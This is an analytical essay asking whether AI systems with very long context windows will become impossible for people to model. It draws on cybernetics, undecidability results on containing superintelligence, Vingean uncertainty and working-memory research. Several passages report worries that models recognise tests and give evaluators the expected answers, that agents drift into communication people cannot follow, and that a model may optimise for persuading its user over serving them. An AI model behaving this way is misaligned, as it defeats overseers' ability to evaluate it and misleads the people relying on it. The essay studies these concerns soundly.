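# Will AI Systems Hold Too Much in Context for Humans to Model Them?

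## What the forecast claims and what it means to model an AI system

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now take in more text at once than a person could read in a working week. Some people forecast that this gap will leave humans unable to predict, explain or check the systems they rely on. The forecast assumes that these systems can hold more information in view than a person can, and that a person would need to hold more than they can to know what the systems will do. A person can accept the first claim and still doubt the second.

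Suppose a food wholesaler gives a model three years of contracts, invoices, delivery logs and emails, and asks where the company could cut costs. The model returns a two-page memo recommending that the company drop its second-largest supplier, and a manager has until Friday to decide whether to do so. The records total about a million tokens, the units of text a language model reads and writes. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so the records run to some 750,000 words. At the average silent reading rate of 238 words a minute given in *The Cognitive Divergence* (Eliav, 2026), reading them once would take the manager more than fifty hours.

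### What the model holds and what the manager holds

The model drew on two stores of information to write the memo. Its weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and they hold what it learned then, such as English, bookkeeping and the usual ways a supply contract goes wrong. Its context is the text it has in view now, here the company's records and the manager's request. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at one time. Its usable context is the longest input on which it still performs a specified task at a specified accuracy. That is usually shorter than the window, so a model with a million-token window may not have used an invoice in the middle of the records.

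The essay *You Exist In The Long Context* treats the context window as a model's short-term memory, and says early models such as GPT-3 had "a bizarre form of amnesia" because so little fitted into it. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that current models predict upcoming words much better than human readers can, and attribute this to the models' stronger short-term memory, the amount of training data, and a stronger long-term memory for that data.

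The manager's counterpart to the context window is working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep active in mind at once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts it at four or five chunks, in a passage from the 2014 book *Superintelligence* that appears as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Bostrom adds that comparing this figure directly with a computer's memory would be misleading, and the same caution applies to context windows. A chunk can stand for a great deal ("the Rotterdam contract" is one chunk to someone who negotiated it), and the manager also has long-term memory, a notepad and colleagues. From here on, "capacity gap" means the difference between how much information an AI system can hold *and use together* and how much a person can, which the advertised size of a context window does not measure.

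Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. The manager can read this visible reasoning, also called chain of thought, but it may not be a faithful record of how the model reached the memo. Researchers worry about losing it. Futurism's *Black Boxed In* describes a paper by forty of them, including DeepMind cofounder Shane Legg, on what might happen if AI stops writing out its reasoning.

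A forecast based on growing context windows starts with the part of an AI system that people can inspect most easily. The context is ordinary text, and the manager can search it, sample it or hand a third of it to an assistant. The weights are billions of unlabeled numbers. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a paper mainly about military AI, distinguishes systems that people could understand in principle but do not in practice from systems that no human, user or developer, is in a position to understand. Opacity in the practical sense depends on the user as much as on the machine. A very long context seems opaque in this sense, because reading it takes hours and staff. The weights are a much better candidate for opacity in principle, since training produced them without anyone overseeing each step.

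### The argument and its three premises

Set out as an argument, the forecast goes like this:

1. **Capacity.** AI systems will hold and use together more information than any person can.
2. **Limits.** Nobody can model a system that holds more than they can.
3. **No help.** Tools and other AI systems will not close the gap.

The forecast is that people will be unable to model the AI systems they depend on. Modeling a system means having a representation of it good enough to answer a specific question about it, such as what it will do, why, or when it will fail.

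The conclusion needs all three premises. If the capacity premise fails because the model drew on only forty pages of the records and made poor use of the rest, the manager can read those forty pages. The limits premise fails if it is only about volume. The wholesaler's accounting software holds every invoice the company ever sent, far more than the manager remembers, but the manager still knows that it will add them up. The version of the limits premise worth testing is about information in combination. The recommendation may rest on a pattern across four hundred invoices, none of which means much alone, and then no short reading list would let the manager see what the model picked up.

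The premise that the manager will have no help is the easiest to overlook, because people tend to picture the manager alone with the memo. But the manager can search the records, ask a second model to argue for keeping the supplier, or call the auditors. A defender of the forecast can reply that a second model with a million-token context needs trusting too, which only moves the problem. That is sometimes true, but the second model's job can be much narrower than the first one's. If the memo claims that deliveries were late on nineteen dates, a tool can pull up those nineteen delivery notes for the manager to read. Checking that a result is correct is called verification, and it may be possible without understanding how anyone found the result. However, confirming that nineteen deliveries were late does not show that dropping the supplier is wise, or that a rival would do better.

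People might be unable to model AI systems for reasons unrelated to context, so refuting one of the forecast's premises would not prove that they can. AFP's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, as saying "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He was referring to models that work out how to reach an answer themselves, whereas older software followed steps set by a programmer. His statement would apply equally to a model with a tiny context window.

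### Four things "model" can mean

Whether the manager can model the system depends on which question the manager has to answer. Four different questions hide behind the one verb.

*Predicting each output* would require the manager to say in advance which supplier the memo would name. That is nearly impossible without going through the same evidence, and a manager who could do it would have no reason to run the model. Familiarity with the system is of limited help. *Update Opacity* (2026) deals with systems that give different outputs for the same input after an update, so a manager who had learned how last year's version behaved could mispredict this year's.

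*Predicting the overall outcome* means predicting whether the company will be better off if it follows the advice. Suppose that twenty-six of the model's thirty previous purchasing recommendations saved money. The manager then has decent grounds for betting that the next one will too, even without knowing what it will be. The grounds are weaker if the first thirty were about packaging and the new one would end a ten-year relationship.

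Authors differ greatly on how much explanation of an AI's mechanism is enough. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sets a very strict standard. In a passage reprinted by Mind Matters (2020), he calls an AI incomprehensible if, for certain of its decisions, no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation. His definition is part of an argument about what is impossible in principle, and a manager making a purchasing decision needs much less. *Update Opacity* requires only that a user understand enough to identify, communicate and act on the main basis for a change in output. "Their late deliveries doubled after they moved warehouses, and the contract lets us out in March" would probably be enough, provided it is true and is the main reason the recommendation changed.

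The philosopher Paul Humphreys's notion of epistemic opacity falls between these. Crooked Timber (2026) paraphrases it as an inability to survey the steps from input to output in time for the person who has to decide. On this account, opacity depends largely on how much time and money are available for the survey. A manager with six months could survey far more than one who must decide by Friday, but might still judge that the work wasn't worth the salary. The same post points out that human minds are often opaque to each other in this sense. If the recommendation had come from a trusted purchasing director with twenty years in the job, the manager could not have traced the steps in that person's head either.

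Modeling an AI system can mean *knowing when it will fail*. Suppose one supplier changed its name halfway through the records and the model counted it as two. A manager who has seen this error before knows to check for name changes, even without knowing why it happens. An engineer who could trace every computation behind this memo might still not know which of next month's memos will be wrong. Human skills come in bundles, so people can safely expect a colleague who can interpret a supply contract to be able to count pallets. AI systems' skills are more uneven, which is what the title of computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, refers to.

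A person can lose one of these abilities and keep another. A manager who cannot guess the memo's contents but has good grounds to expect a good result is doing ordinary delegation. It is more dangerous to have a good average but no idea where the misses fall, because with twenty-six out of thirty, the four failures may be the four largest contracts. A convincing but wrong explanation is also more dangerous, because the manager then stops looking. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, published in *Nature* in 2024, warns of this on a larger scale, describing the risk of a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less".

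If the forecast means that humans won't be able to predict each output, it is nearly true by design and does little harm. A forecast that humans won't be able to predict failures would be alarming, but it is much less obvious that the size of the context determines whether they can.

### Who voices the worry

The most prominent recent statement is "A narrowing window to understand AI", a June 2026 editorial in *Science* by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. In *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024), Horvitz had already described the capabilities of neural networks as emerging faster than our understanding of their principles. The editorial names three trends.

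AI systems increasingly design and refine other AI systems, in what Horvitz and West call "recursive cycles that can outpace human understanding". TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* describes the effect as operational opacity, meaning that people still see the results but find it harder to explain what produces them. AI agents also communicate more and more with each other, and their exchanges may drift away from human language and reasoning. Horvitz and West call this interactional opacity. In the remaining trend, agents that stay active for long periods build detailed models of the people they deal with, including "latent drivers such as fear, uncertainty, and the need for social belonging", so AI comes to understand people better while people understand AI less.

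Two further concerns apply to all these trends. Models may come to recognise tests and give the answers evaluators expect. People may also "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI", which better tools would not fix.

Horvitz and West's demands are fairly modest. They think partial understanding is worth having if it catches risks early, and they do not ask anyone to understand every parameter. Systems that help build other systems should, in their view, produce explanations that people can examine, and communication between agents should stay intelligible. They also want tests closer to real use to supplement the standard benchmarks. Qianlong's *《科学》杂志刊发社论称：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解* (2026), a Chinese account of the editorial, stresses a further demand, that people observe how AI systems reshape human goals and judgments as well as how the systems behave.

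Very little of this is about context size. Long-running agents do accumulate information, but the worry is that the information is about us. Two agents could drift into a private shorthand even with small context windows. Horvitz and West also don't accept that no help will come, since they ask AI systems for explanations, which would make no sense if explanations could not help. For the wholesaler's manager, operational opacity mostly makes it harder to explain the mechanism, and outcomes remain visible. The point about tests is more serious for the manager, because if a model behaves differently under evaluation, people have less reliable evidence for learning when it fails.

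Other writers come closer to the argument from capacity, though each makes only part of it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari imagines an algorithm that warns a prime minister of a coming financial crisis and recommends a response, but offers no reasons because "your brain just can't analyze all the data". This is the wholesaler's case with higher stakes, and it includes a blunt version of the limits premise. But it assumes that the prime minister would need to analyse all the data, when it might be enough to ask which banks are in trouble and have the treasury look at those. In a May 2024 talk to central bankers that The Sociable reported, Harari guessed that perhaps one percent of people understand the financial system, and asked what happens if AI makes finance so complicated that the number falls to zero. That concern is about people being unable to model finance, and has little to do with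 the AI's memory.

In an interview published as Noema's *Mapping AI’s Rapid Advance*, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, put growing context windows first in a list of three developments that would change the world. But he places the point at which people stop understanding later, when agents invent their own language. Because human monitoring alone would be too hard, he also expects AI to check AI, a remedy the forecast rules out. Bostrom suggests that a larger working memory might let digital minds grasp intuitively what humans handle only by "plodding calculation". He does not conclude that humans could not model such minds, and plodding calculation does work in many cases.

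The closest match to the forecast on context capacity is Eliav's preprint of March 2026, which appeared three months before the *Science* editorial. Eliav compares human and AI spans in tokens and argues that ordinary review stops working once an AI's context is about a hundred times what its human reviewer can take in. Eliav also claims that this weakens the three usual grounds for believing what someone tells us: their track record, independent verification, and the authority of an institution behind them. The claim about verification has some merit, but the one about track records is harder to accept, because the manager can count twenty-six successes in thirty without having read the records behind any of them. Eliav is also writing about reviewing outputs, which is narrower than modelling the system. The preprint proposes remedies, such as summaries with links to the source passages,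 that would be pointless if the premise that no help will come were true.

So the full forecast combines claims from these writers, though several of them reject the premise about help, which its conclusion requires. Some scholars would object to the framing itself. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet, and criticise both utopians and pessimists for treating it as something like a separate species. If they are right, the wholesaler has a new piece of equipment and has to work out what it would need to know before letting that equipment choose its suppliers. It would be a mistake to picture this problem as a contest between two memories, one much larger than the other.

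## Theoretical arguments on whether a smaller mind can model a larger one

Several people have proved results close to the forecast's limits premise, that nobody can model a system which holds more than they do. These results come from cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), information theory and the theory of computation. The mathematics is mostly sound. The weak point is usually in applying the theorem to a case like the wholesaler's, where a manager has to judge one memo by Friday and doesn't need an answer that is exact or universal.

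### Variety, regulators and models

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, published the law of requisite variety in 1956. Variety is the number of states an observer can tell apart, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, which expresses it in bits. Ashby pictured a regulator R responding to disturbances D, with the two together determining an outcome O. In bits, the law is:

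V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

If a machine can go wrong in 64 ways (6 bits) and its operator has 8 possible responses (3 bits), the operator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below 8 (3 bits). The operator would need 64 responses to hold the outcome constant. This suggests that an AI system with vastly more possible behaviours than its overseer has responses will produce results the overseer can't prevent.

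But the inequality holds only if, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Oversight often doesn't meet that condition. If the manager declines to act on a bad memo, the company keeps its suppliers, whatever the memo said. The manager still has to know when to decline, and Ashby's law applies to information as well as responses. To remove a given number of bits of variety from the outcomes, a regulator must receive at least that many bits about the disturbances. But a choice between accepting and declining uses at most one bit per memo.

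Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant later asked whether a good regulator must also be a model of what it regulates. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) describes a system whose states occur with fixed probabilities. A regulator responds to each state with an action, possibly chosen at random, and the state and action together determine the outcome. A regulator is best if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes, which measures in bits how spread out they are.

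To prove this, suppose that in some state one of these best regulators sometimes takes an action leading to one outcome and sometimes an action leading to another. Moving a little probability from one action to the other, in the right direction, makes the outcomes more uneven and so lowers their entropy, which means the regulator wasn't one of the best. All the actions it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing the outcomes. A function *h* then assigns one action to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call a regulator that works this way a model.

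This is a very thin sense of "model". The function can map a million states to two actions, so the regulator may carry almost no information about the system. The slogan is also stronger than the theorem. Conant and Ashby themselves point out that a regulator can do equally well without being a model in their sense, though it will be "unnecessarily complex". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that the original paper doesn't strictly prove the claim in its title. They add that researchers in artificial life have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent internal model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) argues that the theorem is of little immediate use for neural networks because its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

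Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement. They count an agent as a good regulator if, from some starting states, it and its environment stay within a "good set" of states forever, as when a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C. They prove that an observer can interpret any such agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment, which the agent updates consistently in response to new sensor input. These beliefs depend partly on the observer, so another observer might attribute different ones. They can also be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues explain the agents that seem to regulate without a model.

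So the cybernetic results do little to support the forecast. An overseer who keeps an AI's results acceptable must respond suitably to what it does, but may know next to nothing else about it. However, the rule "accept the memo if it is sound, otherwise reject it" has only two possible outputs, and all the difficulty lies in working out which one applies. Conant and Ashby's theorem does not measure that difficulty.

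### Counting bits

The clearest argument that a smaller mind cannot model a larger one exactly is a counting argument. A memory of B bits has 2^B possible states, so if a system has more configurations than that, at least two must correspond to the same memory state. Anyone relying on that memory cannot tell them apart. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each token carries up to 17 bits. A context of a million tokens can therefore take up to 17 million bits to describe exactly, and nobody keeps that many arbitrary bits in working memory.

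All of that is true, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the manager only needs to know enough to answer one question, not hold an exact description of the system. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), DeepMind's Shane Legg shows how much difference this makes by studying programs that read a sequence of bits and guess the next one. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and a predictor has learned a sequence once it stops making mistakes.

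Very simple predictors can learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, if a sequence is a million random bits followed by zeros forever, a predictor that always guesses zero will be wrong about half a million times and then never again, although the sequence contains far more information than the predictor does. But Legg proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n, so a simple predictor can't learn all sequences up to a high level of complexity.

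The reason is that for any predictor, it is possible to build a sequence that at each step does the opposite of what the predictor predicts. The program that generates the sequence consists of a copy of the predictor and a few extra lines, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor it defeats. This partly supports the forecast, since no small mind can predict every large system. But a mind of any size can also fail to predict something about as complex as itself, so people with bigger memories would still face systems they couldn't predict.

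### The "intelligence horizon"

*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, February 2026) tries to derive a limit on understanding from physics. It starts from Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. An agent with a limited power supply can therefore process only so many bits in a given time, a limit Li calls the agent's "semantic constant". Li defines the agent's intelligence horizon as the set of changes in the world whose shortest description, given the present state and the agent's action, fits within that limit. The agent can grasp a change inside the horizon as a single meaningful step, while a change outside it looks like an opaque process that the agent can only watch or simulate.

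A superintelligence would have a far larger constant than a person. Li infers that people could check that its actions succeeded but never learn why, which Li calls "Check-but-never-Know". The main example is Move 37 in the second game that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Human experts first thought the move was a mistake and later recognised it as decisive.

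The brain's power consumption of about 20 watts, to which Li ties the human limit, doesn't explain why people read slowly and forget. At body temperature, Landauer's minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so 20 watts would allow roughly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If heat were the only constraint, the manager could take in the wholesaler's entire records in a few millionths of a billionth of a second. More power doesn't bring understanding either, since a two-kilowatt kettle uses a hundred times as much as a brain.

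Li's argument also depends on AlphaGo's strategy being algorithmically irreducible, and the paper gives no evidence that it was. For Li, understanding a move means breaking it into a chain of steps that each fit within the human limit, and no such chain exists if the machine's strategy is irreducible. The experts' change of mind about Move 37 suggests that they could see at least part of its point afterwards, and researchers have since taught grandmasters chess concepts extracted from an AI. A weaker version of the idea seems right. Some true explanations may have no short form, and people will not be able to follow those. The physics doesn't help determine how common such explanations are.

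### Rice's theorem and containment

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that the halting problem is unsolvable, meaning that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953 to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks, that some programs have and others don't. No procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property. "Never harms anyone" seems to be a property of this kind.

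*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the halting problem to argue that no function can always determine whether a program would harm people. Suppose there were such a function, Harm(R, D), that always reported correctly whether program R would harm people when run on input D. One could then write a program that first runs an arbitrary program T on an input I, in isolation from the world, and then does something harmful. This combined program harms people if and only if T stops, so Harm could be used to solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, Harm cannot exist.

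To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. If so, no single algorithm can decide in every case whether to let it act. They are more careful than their title suggests, accepting that approximate methods exist and could at best leave an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. They also note that people are reasonably confident in the billions of programs already running on phones and computers without any formal guarantee of safety, but they doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence.

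The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied within weeks of publication in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The reply points out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, while engineers care about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Developers could also design an AI not to run arbitrary subroutines.

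CSER is clearly right about the logic. Its suggestion about design is harder to accept now than it was in 2021, because AI agents routinely write and run their own code, and much of their value comes from that. CSER acknowledges that a program can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

Other researchers have tried to save the guarantee by restricting what people build. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI meets a given standard of behaviour. They propose building AI systems from a finite set of operations already proved safe, and guaranteeing that the systems always halt. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that this only works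 for one fixed system at a time. A procedure can always decide whether a fixed finite system meets the standard, although in the worst case it would take impossibly long. If the system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can tell in general whether a safety property that holds today will survive the next change.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that getting help would not solve the problem, because any supervisor able to audit a fully general AI would have to be equally general and would therefore need a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. This is close to a formal version of the forecast's premise that tools and other AI systems will not close the gap. But the argument is about certifying everything a system might ever do, and a tool that only pulls up delivery notes for the manager does not have to be that general. Even if no algorithm can settle every change in advance, it may still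 be possible to prove that a particular change is safe.

### Unpredictable programs can be tiny

These theorems are about the worst case, which even a small program can produce. The best illustrations are Turing machines, imaginary computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. The Busy Beaver problem asks for the largest number of steps that a machine with a given number of states can run on a blank tape before it halts. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) proved that the answer for five states and two symbols is 47,176,870, but the answer for six states is still unknown.

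One obstacle is a machine called Antihydra, whose table has only twelve entries. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes its long-run behaviour as a procedure simple enough to do by hand, using a counter that starts at 0 and a value that starts at 4.

- If the value is even, halve it, triple the result and add 2. Raise the counter by 2.
- If the value is odd, subtract 1, halve it, triple the result and add 3. Lower the counter by 1.
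- If the value is odd and the counter is already at 0, the machine halts.

The run begins (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36). If odd and even values occur about equally often, the counter gains half a point per round on average and drifts away from zero, so the machine almost certainly never halts. As of October 2026, nobody had proved this. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* describes Antihydra as the smallest open problem in mathematics on the Busy Beaver scale. On 30 October 2026, bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, a page that tracks the six-state problem, listed 608 undecided machines, counting equivalent ones once.

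A person can hold the whole of Antihydra in mind, with a good description of how it behaves, and still be unable to say for certain whether it halts. Dos Santos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a system on the company's Gemini model that looks for short exact rules describing such machines. It found rules, with computer-checked proofs, for eleven machines that nobody had previously analysed, but whether those eleven halt is still unknown. Other questions about Antihydra are easy to answer, since anyone can work out what it will do next or run it to see whether it halts within a thousand rounds.

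Alfonseca and colleagues also discuss busy beavers, but draw the opposite conclusion. They reason that if machines this small are so hard to decide, a superintelligent machine with an arbitrarily large number of states must be harder. That doesn't follow, because a program with a billion lines that each print a full stop is as easy to predict as a program with one such line. Rice's theorem would still hold if every person had a better memory than every AI, and it applies to programs written in the 1950s. It gives us reason to be modest about software in general, but no reason to expect people's understanding to fail as context windows grow.

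### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

The argument that depends on a gap between two minds comes from fiction writing. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer, wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the idea: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that writers face the same problem whenever they imagine intelligences greater than their own.

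LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* argues this using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact move in any position could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. People who play worse than Deep Blue, including its programmers, therefore cannot predict all its moves.

This is a good argument, but it depends on a gap in skill, so a large memory matters only if it makes for better chess. It also applies only to people predicting unaided, since someone with a second copy of Deep Blue on the same settings could find its next move by running the copy. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes another source of surprises. An AI that is less competent than a person overall might still have unpredictable strategies if it searches parts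 of a rich field that people find hard to explore.

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they could predict that it would try to win and would usually succeed. This state of mind, in which someone becomes less sure of a system's next action and more sure of the result, is called "Vingean uncertainty."

To resolve this apparent contradiction, the LessWrong entry adds a second player, RandomBlue. Suppose a spectator has no idea which of twenty legal moves Deep Blue will choose and gives each a probability of 5%. RandomBlue draws its moves from those same probabilities. The spectator then has the same expectations about each player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose badly. A strange move from Deep Blue suggests a strong idea that the spectator missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The spectator cannot work out how the game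 will end from the probabilities of single moves, because that would require following every possible continuation.

Predicting the result of a chess game requires knowing the player's goal and its skill relative to the opponent. Elo ratings measure skill. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, and making this forecast requires only the two ratings, with no knowledge of chess. The goal is even easier to know, because the rules define winning and the programmers built Deep Blue to win.

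The manager has weaker grounds for judging both the model's skill and its goal. The evidence of skill is a short and possibly unrepresentative run of past recommendations. The goal is the bigger problem, because the model may recommend what will save the company money or what the manager will find convincing, and for long stretches both goals would produce the same memos. If the model has the wrong goal, greater skill makes things worse. If someone had set Deep Blue to lose, a spectator who bet on it without knowing this would be confident and wrong, and a stronger Deep Blue would lose more reliably.

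Partial knowledge can still be useful. The LessWrong entry gives the example of an alien machine with superconducting cables. Someone could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the aliens wanted the electricity for. The barrier also doesn't apply everywhere. In noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, so no machine can surprise them by playing better.

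People who build AI systems that build others are in the same position as Deep Blue's programmers. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that whoever approves a successor's design must do so without knowing exactly what it will perceive, think or do. This is uncomfortable, but boards also appoint chief executives without knowing exactly what they will do.

### How a small model can be enough

The counting argument does not rule out a model that omits most of the system's detail. Li makes a good case for such models before turning to the intelligence horizon. Engineers can predict how a gas will expand without tracking its particles, because pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another in a regular way whatever the individual molecules do. Li calls the step from particles to such quantities coarse-graining. It maps a huge number of detailed states onto a few classes, and it works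 when the classes are enough to predict what happens next at that level. A coarse model of the gas cannot predict where a given molecule will be in a minute, but few people need that prediction.

For the same reason, the answer to a yes-or-no question takes only one bit to store. How easily a person can find that bit depends on the system. A person can easily predict whether a gas will expand, but nobody has found an easy way to determine whether Antihydra halts.

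Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gave another reason for hope in a 1962 essay, *The Architecture of Complexity*. Many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. Simon's example was a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Heat evens out quickly within a room and slowly across the building. One can therefore predict a cubicle's temperature over the next few minutes without considering the other rooms, and the building's temperature over a day using only an average for each room.

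A system takes much less work to model if its parts fall into groups that affect one another only through averages. A thousand parts that can all affect one another form 499,500 pairs. If they are instead divided into a hundred such groups of ten, there are 4,500 pairs of parts within the groups and 4,950 pairs of groups. A person could study the 45 pairs in one group at a time, and a team could divide up the rest.

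AI systems may not be nearly decomposable. Programmers divide ordinary software into modules on purpose, partly so that colleagues can understand it. Training is not designed to divide a neural network's weights this way, so any modules in them are a side effect. Simon also noted that complex systems without such a structure may exist and largely escape our observation and understanding. People would then overestimate how decomposable the world is, because they mostly see the decomposable parts. Each supplier's contract in the wholesaler's records is fairly self-contained, but a recommendation based on a pattern across four hundred invoices from different suppliers is not.

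A person can also check a result without modelling the mind that produced it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole announced that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. The search had reportedly taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone can check the answer with one long multiplication. The checker doesn't have to know how Cole found the factors or be nearly as good at finding them. Checking is enough for someone who only wants the factors, though Li presents "Check-but-never-Know" as a loss. Many puzzles and scheduling problems are also easier to check than to solve, and computer-checked proofs extend this advantage to mathematics on a large scale.

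Verification works less well for the memo, because it needs a criterion that somebody can state and apply, and "this is the right supplier to drop" doesn't come with one. Claims that something does not exist are particularly hard to verify. The manager needs only one name and a price quote to confirm that a cheaper supplier exists, but may have to repeat the whole search to confirm that none does.

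### Parity, majority and a million bits

A small example shows how much depends on a system's structure. Suppose a system reads a million bits and then gives a one-word answer. Each bit independently has a 60% chance of being a one, so about 600,000 are ones. A person wants to predict the answer but has time to look at only a few of the bits.

Suppose the system reports parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even. Its method is simple, needing only one bit of memory that it flips every time it reads a one. But reading a sample of the bits hardly helps a person predict the answer. With k bits still unread, the best possible guess is right with probability (1 + 0.2ᵏ)/2, which is 60% with one bit unread, 52% with two and 50.4% with three. With ten unread out of a million, the advantage over tossing a coin is about five in a hundred million.

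Now suppose the system reports whether its input has more ones or more zeros. If 60% of the bits are ones, a random sample of 100 bits will contain about 60 ones, give or take 5. The sample can mislead only if the ones fall about two standard deviations short, to 50 or fewer. Someone who goes with the sample's majority, and tosses a coin if it is a tie, will therefore predict the system's answer about 98% of the time. A sample of 100 bits would work almost as well if the system had read a billion. A narrower margin, however, requires a larger sample. If only 51% of the bits were ones, the same accuracy would require a sample of roughly 10,500.

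Both systems take in the same amount of information and use all of it, so the capacity gap between system and person is the same in both cases. Yet the majority is easy to predict from a sample, while predicting the parity is hopeless, because flipping any single bit changes the parity, whereas it would take about 100,000 well-chosen flips to change the majority.

People could compute parity by dividing up the work. A thousand clerks could take a thousand bits each and report "odd" or "even", and a supervisor could get the answer by checking whether the number of "odd" reports was odd. Nobody would have to keep more than one bit in mind. Someone who only samples the bits fails because the answer depends on every bit, so someone or something has to read them all. The obstacle is reading time, which help can overcome, and working memory matters little.

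A third system is more worrying than either. It reports the majority, except when twenty particular bits are all ones, in which case it reports the opposite. That happens about once in 27,000 runs. Someone predicting from samples of 100 bits would still be right about 98% of the time, and thirty trial runs would almost certainly not include an exception. The person would predict the system's usual behavior very well but have no idea when it will fail. A much larger memory would not tell them which twenty bits matter, but anyone who knew could predict the exceptions by checking only those bits.

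The recommendation in the wholesaler's memo could depend on the records in all three ways. Nineteen late deliveries add up like a majority, and the manager can judge them from a sample. A termination clause on one page of one contract is more like the twenty bits, since it can reverse the recommendation and a sample will probably miss it. If the recommendation depended on the invoices as parity depends on its bits, changing any one invoice would change the recommendation, and the manager would have good reason not to follow it. It therefore makes sense to ask which changes to the records would have changed the model's recommendation before asking how much the model has read.

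## Measurements of how much people can hold and read

In the counting argument, a person is a memory of B bits, but the value of B is unspecified. Psychologists have been trying to estimate it since the 1950s, and their estimates depend heavily on what they count and how much time the person has.

### Seven items or four

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller noted that people who hear a list of unrelated items once can repeat about seven of them, and that this number depends little on how much information each item carries. People can repeat about nine binary digits, which carry one bit each, and about five words picked at random from a list of a thousand, which carry about ten bits each. The five words carry about fifty bits in total, far more than the nine digits, so the limit is not a fixed number of bits. Miller concluded that short-term memory holds a limited number of chunks, a chunk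 being any group of items that the person treats as a unit.

People can remember more by making their chunks bigger. Miller described how the psychologist Sidney Smith practised converting each group of three binary digits into a single digit from 0 to 7 while listening, so that 101 became 5 and 001 became 1. Smith could eventually repeat about forty binary digits. This didn't require a bigger memory, because Smith could already repeat twelve digits between 0 and 7, which represent 36 binary digits.

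Miller's limit of seven is hard to interpret because the experimenter can't see how people group items into chunks. A listener may notice that 1, 9, 4, 5 is a year, or may rehearse the list by muttering it. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2001) gathered experiments that prevent grouping or rehearsal, for example by showing items too briefly for people to group them, or by making people repeat an irrelevant word aloud. Each item is then probably its own chunk, and the limit averages about four. Cowan calls this the pure capacity limit. Miller's seven is a compound limit, which includes an unknown amount added by grouping and rehearsal.

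The limit of four items isn't fixed either. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* collects results in which people recalled around eight digits and close to six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) compare Cowan's model with a rival that has seven units, and they say that how to assess the limit is still an open question. Which model is right hardly matters for the forecast, because both numbers are tiny next to any context window.

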